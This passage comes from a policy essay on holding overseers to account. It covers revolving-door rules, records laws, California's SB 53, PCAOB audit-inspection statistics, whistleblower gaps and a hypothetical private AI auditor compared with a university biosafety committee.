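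A waiting period before officials can work for companies they oversaw delays any reward for leniency. American law mostly restricts what former officials can do in a new job, rather than whether they can take it. A former official may never represent a company before the government on a specific case she handled personally, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. But she can usually join the company at once and advise its lobbyists. Senior bank examiners face a stricter rule and may not take any pay from a bank they supervised until a year after leaving their agency. Congress passed that rule in 2004, after the examiner in charge of supervising Riggs Bank had gone to work there.

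How long officials should have to wait before joining a company they oversaw is unclear. Patent examiners seem to have favoured likely employers before they had any offer, and a job next year may tempt an official nearly as much as a job now. A longer wait would make the job less tempting but would also deter recruits. If a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, a two-year wait could cost her $2 million. An agency could pay people while they wait, or apply the wait only to experts who cleared the company, as De Chiara and Schwarz's model suggests.

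### Reasons, meetings and records

American agencies must explain their rules and release many of their records on request. Agencies run by several members and most federal advisory committees must also hold most of their meetings in public. Agencies can get around the open-meetings law quite easily, because it applies only to meetings with enough members to make a decision. On a commission of five, two members can usually settle a matter in private and then hold the public discussion for show.

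Public records laws have wider gaps. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts classified material, internal deliberations and confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies as confidential if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government on a promise of privacy. Nearly everything a developer shows a government testing institute could meet that test.

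The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier AI law, handles secrecy better in one respect. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version.

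The law requires much less openness about what the state does with the information it receives. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but the state's public records law covers neither. A legislative analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers dropped a requirement to publish the assessments of internal models. If the office receives a worrying summary and does nothing, outsiders will have no easy way to find out.

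### Courts, legislatures and audit offices

A court can overturn an agency's decision, but American judges rarely review a decision not to enforce the law. This favours the industry, because a company can sue over a fine, while people whom a fine would have protected usually can't sue when the agency drops an investigation. The courts are therefore better at restraining an overzealous overseer than at making a captured one act.

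Legislatures can question officials about inaction and demand confidential files, but they have little time and often start investigating only after a disaster. Kramer says that Congress has not strongly overseen the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board for many years, although it came close to abolishing the board in 2025. The House passed a bill that would have done so, but the Senate removed that provision.

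An inspector general works inside an agency, investigates it, and reports to its head and to Congress. Inspectors general uncovered much of what is known about the Minerals Management Service and NIH's handling of EcoHealth. But the president can dismiss most of them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and the reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without notice. A federal judge ruled in September that this was unlawful but did not reinstate them, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

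The GAO is safer because it works for Congress. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. But the GAO can't order anyone to do anything, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law. After Davis-Besse, the nuclear regulator rejected some of the GAO's advice, as it was free to do.

### Inspecting the auditors

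The PCAOB is the best-documented attempt to oversee private auditors. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and check the working papers. The most serious type of finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence. The company's accounts may still be correct. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, also warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are not a full assessment of a firm.

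The table gives the deficiency rate for the four largest firms and the PCAOB's enforcement against all firms and auditors. The rates come from Thomson Reuters and Flook (2026), and the enforcement figures from Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*.

| Year | Deficient audits, four largest firms | Enforcement actions | Fines in cases about audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 17 | $1.5 million |
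| 2021 | 16% | 21 | $1.1 million |
| 2022 | 26% | 42 | $10.5 million |
| 2023 | 26% | 46 | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | 20% | 51 | $35.5 million |
| 2025 | 8% | 37 | $17.6 million |

While Erica Williams chaired the board, from January 2022 to July 2025, it imposed 76% of all the fines in audit cases in its history, although a single $25 million fine made up most of the 2024 total. After she left, the board concluded only five audit cases in the rest of 2025, with fines of about $0.3 million. The number of cases was already low before she left, with only ten in the second half of 2024.

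Kramer doubts that the largest firms improved as much in 2025 as the inspection reports suggest. Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and then to 5%. He calculates that chance alone would produce a fall as large as the one in the four firms' combined rate about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%.

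Kramer also noticed that the board had dated all four firms' previous reports the same day, but this time spread the dates over nine weeks, with Ernst & Young's last. A firm has 30 days to contest a draft with the board, and another 30 after the final report to ask the SEC for a review. One law firm told clients in July 2026 that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings. Kramer suspects that the board removed some findings at the firms' request, but he admits that this is speculation. The law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret.

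His explanation is open to doubt. The acting chair had already reported better preliminary results in 2025, before the new chair took office. The four firms' rate was 12% in 2020, so 8% looks less unusual over a longer period. Inspectors may have been unusually strict in the years between. Kramer's odds also assume that inspectors chose equally difficult audits in both years. Audits by other firms improved too, though less sharply. The share of faulty brokerage audits fell from over 75% to 66%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

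The board's other recent decisions don't settle the matter. In August it planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it revoked the registrations of 97 audit firms, the most it had ever revoked at once (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). It also set up five enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). A board could be strict with small firms and lenient with the largest ones. The two smaller firms it inspects every year still had deficiency rates of 33% and 34%.

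A deficiency rate depends on both how well the auditors work and how strict the inspectors are, so the rate alone can't show which changed. The PCAOB could separate the two by having a second team re-inspect a random sample of audits, much as engineering colleges rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat. It could also publish how many findings disappeared between the draft and final reports, though Congress might have to loosen the secrecy rules first. For now, Kramer advises the audit committees of listed companies to ask their auditors for the drafts, which the auditors are free to share.

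### Protection for people who report problems

Employees often know about a problem before any inspector does. California's law bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. According to Tech Policy Press, they must update the whistleblower every month and their directors every quarter, excluding any director the whistleblower has accused.

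The protection has odd limits. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee who expects a model to help kill 40 people is not protected unless the developer is also breaking a law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that New York protects people who report serious danger to even one person. The California rule also covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, and courts may have to decide whether that means a small safety team or a large part of the company.

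Any employee can report a breach of the law itself, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But the state's penalty for retaliation by a company with revenue above $500 million is at most $10,000. A lawsuit could cost a developer more, since an employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees, and the employer has to prove it had another reason to act.

Lawmakers removed protection for contractors from the bill before it passed, and LawAI points out that companies often use contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators either. If METR reported a developer to the attorney general, this law would not stop the developer from ending METR's access. An employee who confided in an embedded evaluator might also be unprotected, because the law doesn't list evaluators among the people she can tell.

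Federal law has not filled these gaps. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from three senators of each party, would protect people who report AI security weaknesses or violations. It went to committee in May 2025, and Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 1792*, listed no further action as of June 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's office says 22 groups have asked the committee's chairman to support the bill. It also says AI companies' alleged use of restrictive confidentiality agreements discourages people from going to the government.

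### More overseers, and some who aren't experts

A second overseer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two overseers has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will catch it 84% of the time. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and its chance falls to 35%, at least one will catch it only 58% of the time, which is slightly worse than one careful overseer working alone.

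Legislators can reduce this danger by giving each overseer its own access to the evidence and a duty to publish separately. They should also decide who makes the final decision, to avoid disputes like the one between Boston University and NIH.

Citizen panels bring in people who don't depend on the industry for jobs. Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a panel on DNA research in 1976 and made its advice local law the following year. Such panels are better suited to deciding how much risk a community should accept than to judging whether a model could help someone make a virus. The easiest way to control a panel is to choose its members and witnesses. A panel chosen by lot, with money to call its own experts, would be harder to control, though its members would still need months to learn the subject.

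### The price of accountability

Anyone who can hold an overseer to account can also obstruct it. Audit firms' right to contest findings protects them from careless inspectors, but it also gives the firms with the best lawyers two chances to delay or remove bad news. The SEC can use its control of the audit regulator's budget to curb waste or to punish strict oversight. Opponents of an agency can overwhelm its staff with requests for records, and a small testing institute would have to take people off its tests to answer them.

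Accountability rules can also drive away the experts an overseer needs. Someone who leaves an AI company for a testing institute may have to sell shares, accept much lower pay, face hostile hearings and then wait before returning to industry. Each demand is reasonable, but together they may mean that the institute can hire only people without better offers.

When delay is dangerous, some checks on an overseer can reasonably come after its decision. For example, an overseer could suspend a model or an experiment at once and then have 30 days to justify the suspension to a court. Approvals can usually wait for a second opinion, since a company or laboratory loses only time.

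### An AI auditor and a biosafety committee

Few of these rules bind private evaluators. Open-meetings laws, records laws and inspectors general cover public bodies, and *Trump v. Slaughter* does not affect organisations without government power. Evaluators must honour their contracts and not commit fraud, Congress can summon them, and those that are American charities must publish a yearly tax return. The FTC can also investigate evaluators, as it is doing with METR. California requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to developers, not evaluators.

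Suppose Harbour, a private audit firm, checks a large Californian AI developer's safety controls under the White House accord. Suppose also that the biosafety committee of a nearby private university with NIH grants reviews a colleague's plan to alter a virus.

| Mechanism | Harbour | Biosafety committee |
|---|---|---|
| Protected term | **Gap:** the developer can replace it | **Gap:** the university can replace members |
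| Secure funding | **Gap:** the developer pays | **Gap:** the university pays |
| Recusal and waiting periods | Only what its contract or a voluntary standard demands | Members can't review their own projects; **gap:** they can review a close colleague's |
| Reasons and records | **Gap:** it reports to a board committee | NIH expects the university to post minutes, but sensitive details can stay out |
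| Courts, legislature, audit offices | Lawsuits and congressional summons; **gap:** no routine public audit | The health department's inspector general and the GAO can examine NIH-funded work |
| Inspection of its work | **Gap:** nobody repeats its tests | NIH can visit; **gap:** nobody routinely repeats its reviews |
| Whistleblowers | **Gap:** the developer's staff may be unprotected if they tell only Harbour | Federal law protects grantees' staff who report a serious public danger connected with the grant |
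| Overlapping overseers | Only those the developer invites | At least two outside members, NIH and sometimes the city |

The committee has fewer gaps, mainly because the university wants federal grants. The most important gap is that its members judge people they work with. Universities could swap their riskiest proposals so that each committee reviews strangers' work, but scientists might object to showing unpublished plans to competitors.

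Harbour's worst problem is that the developer can drop it after a critical report without telling anyone why. Accounting has a low-cost remedy. An American listed company that changes its auditor must promptly announce the change and describe any recent disagreements over its accounts, and the old auditor must state publicly whether it agrees with that description. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to AI developers without creating an agency or revealing trade secrets.
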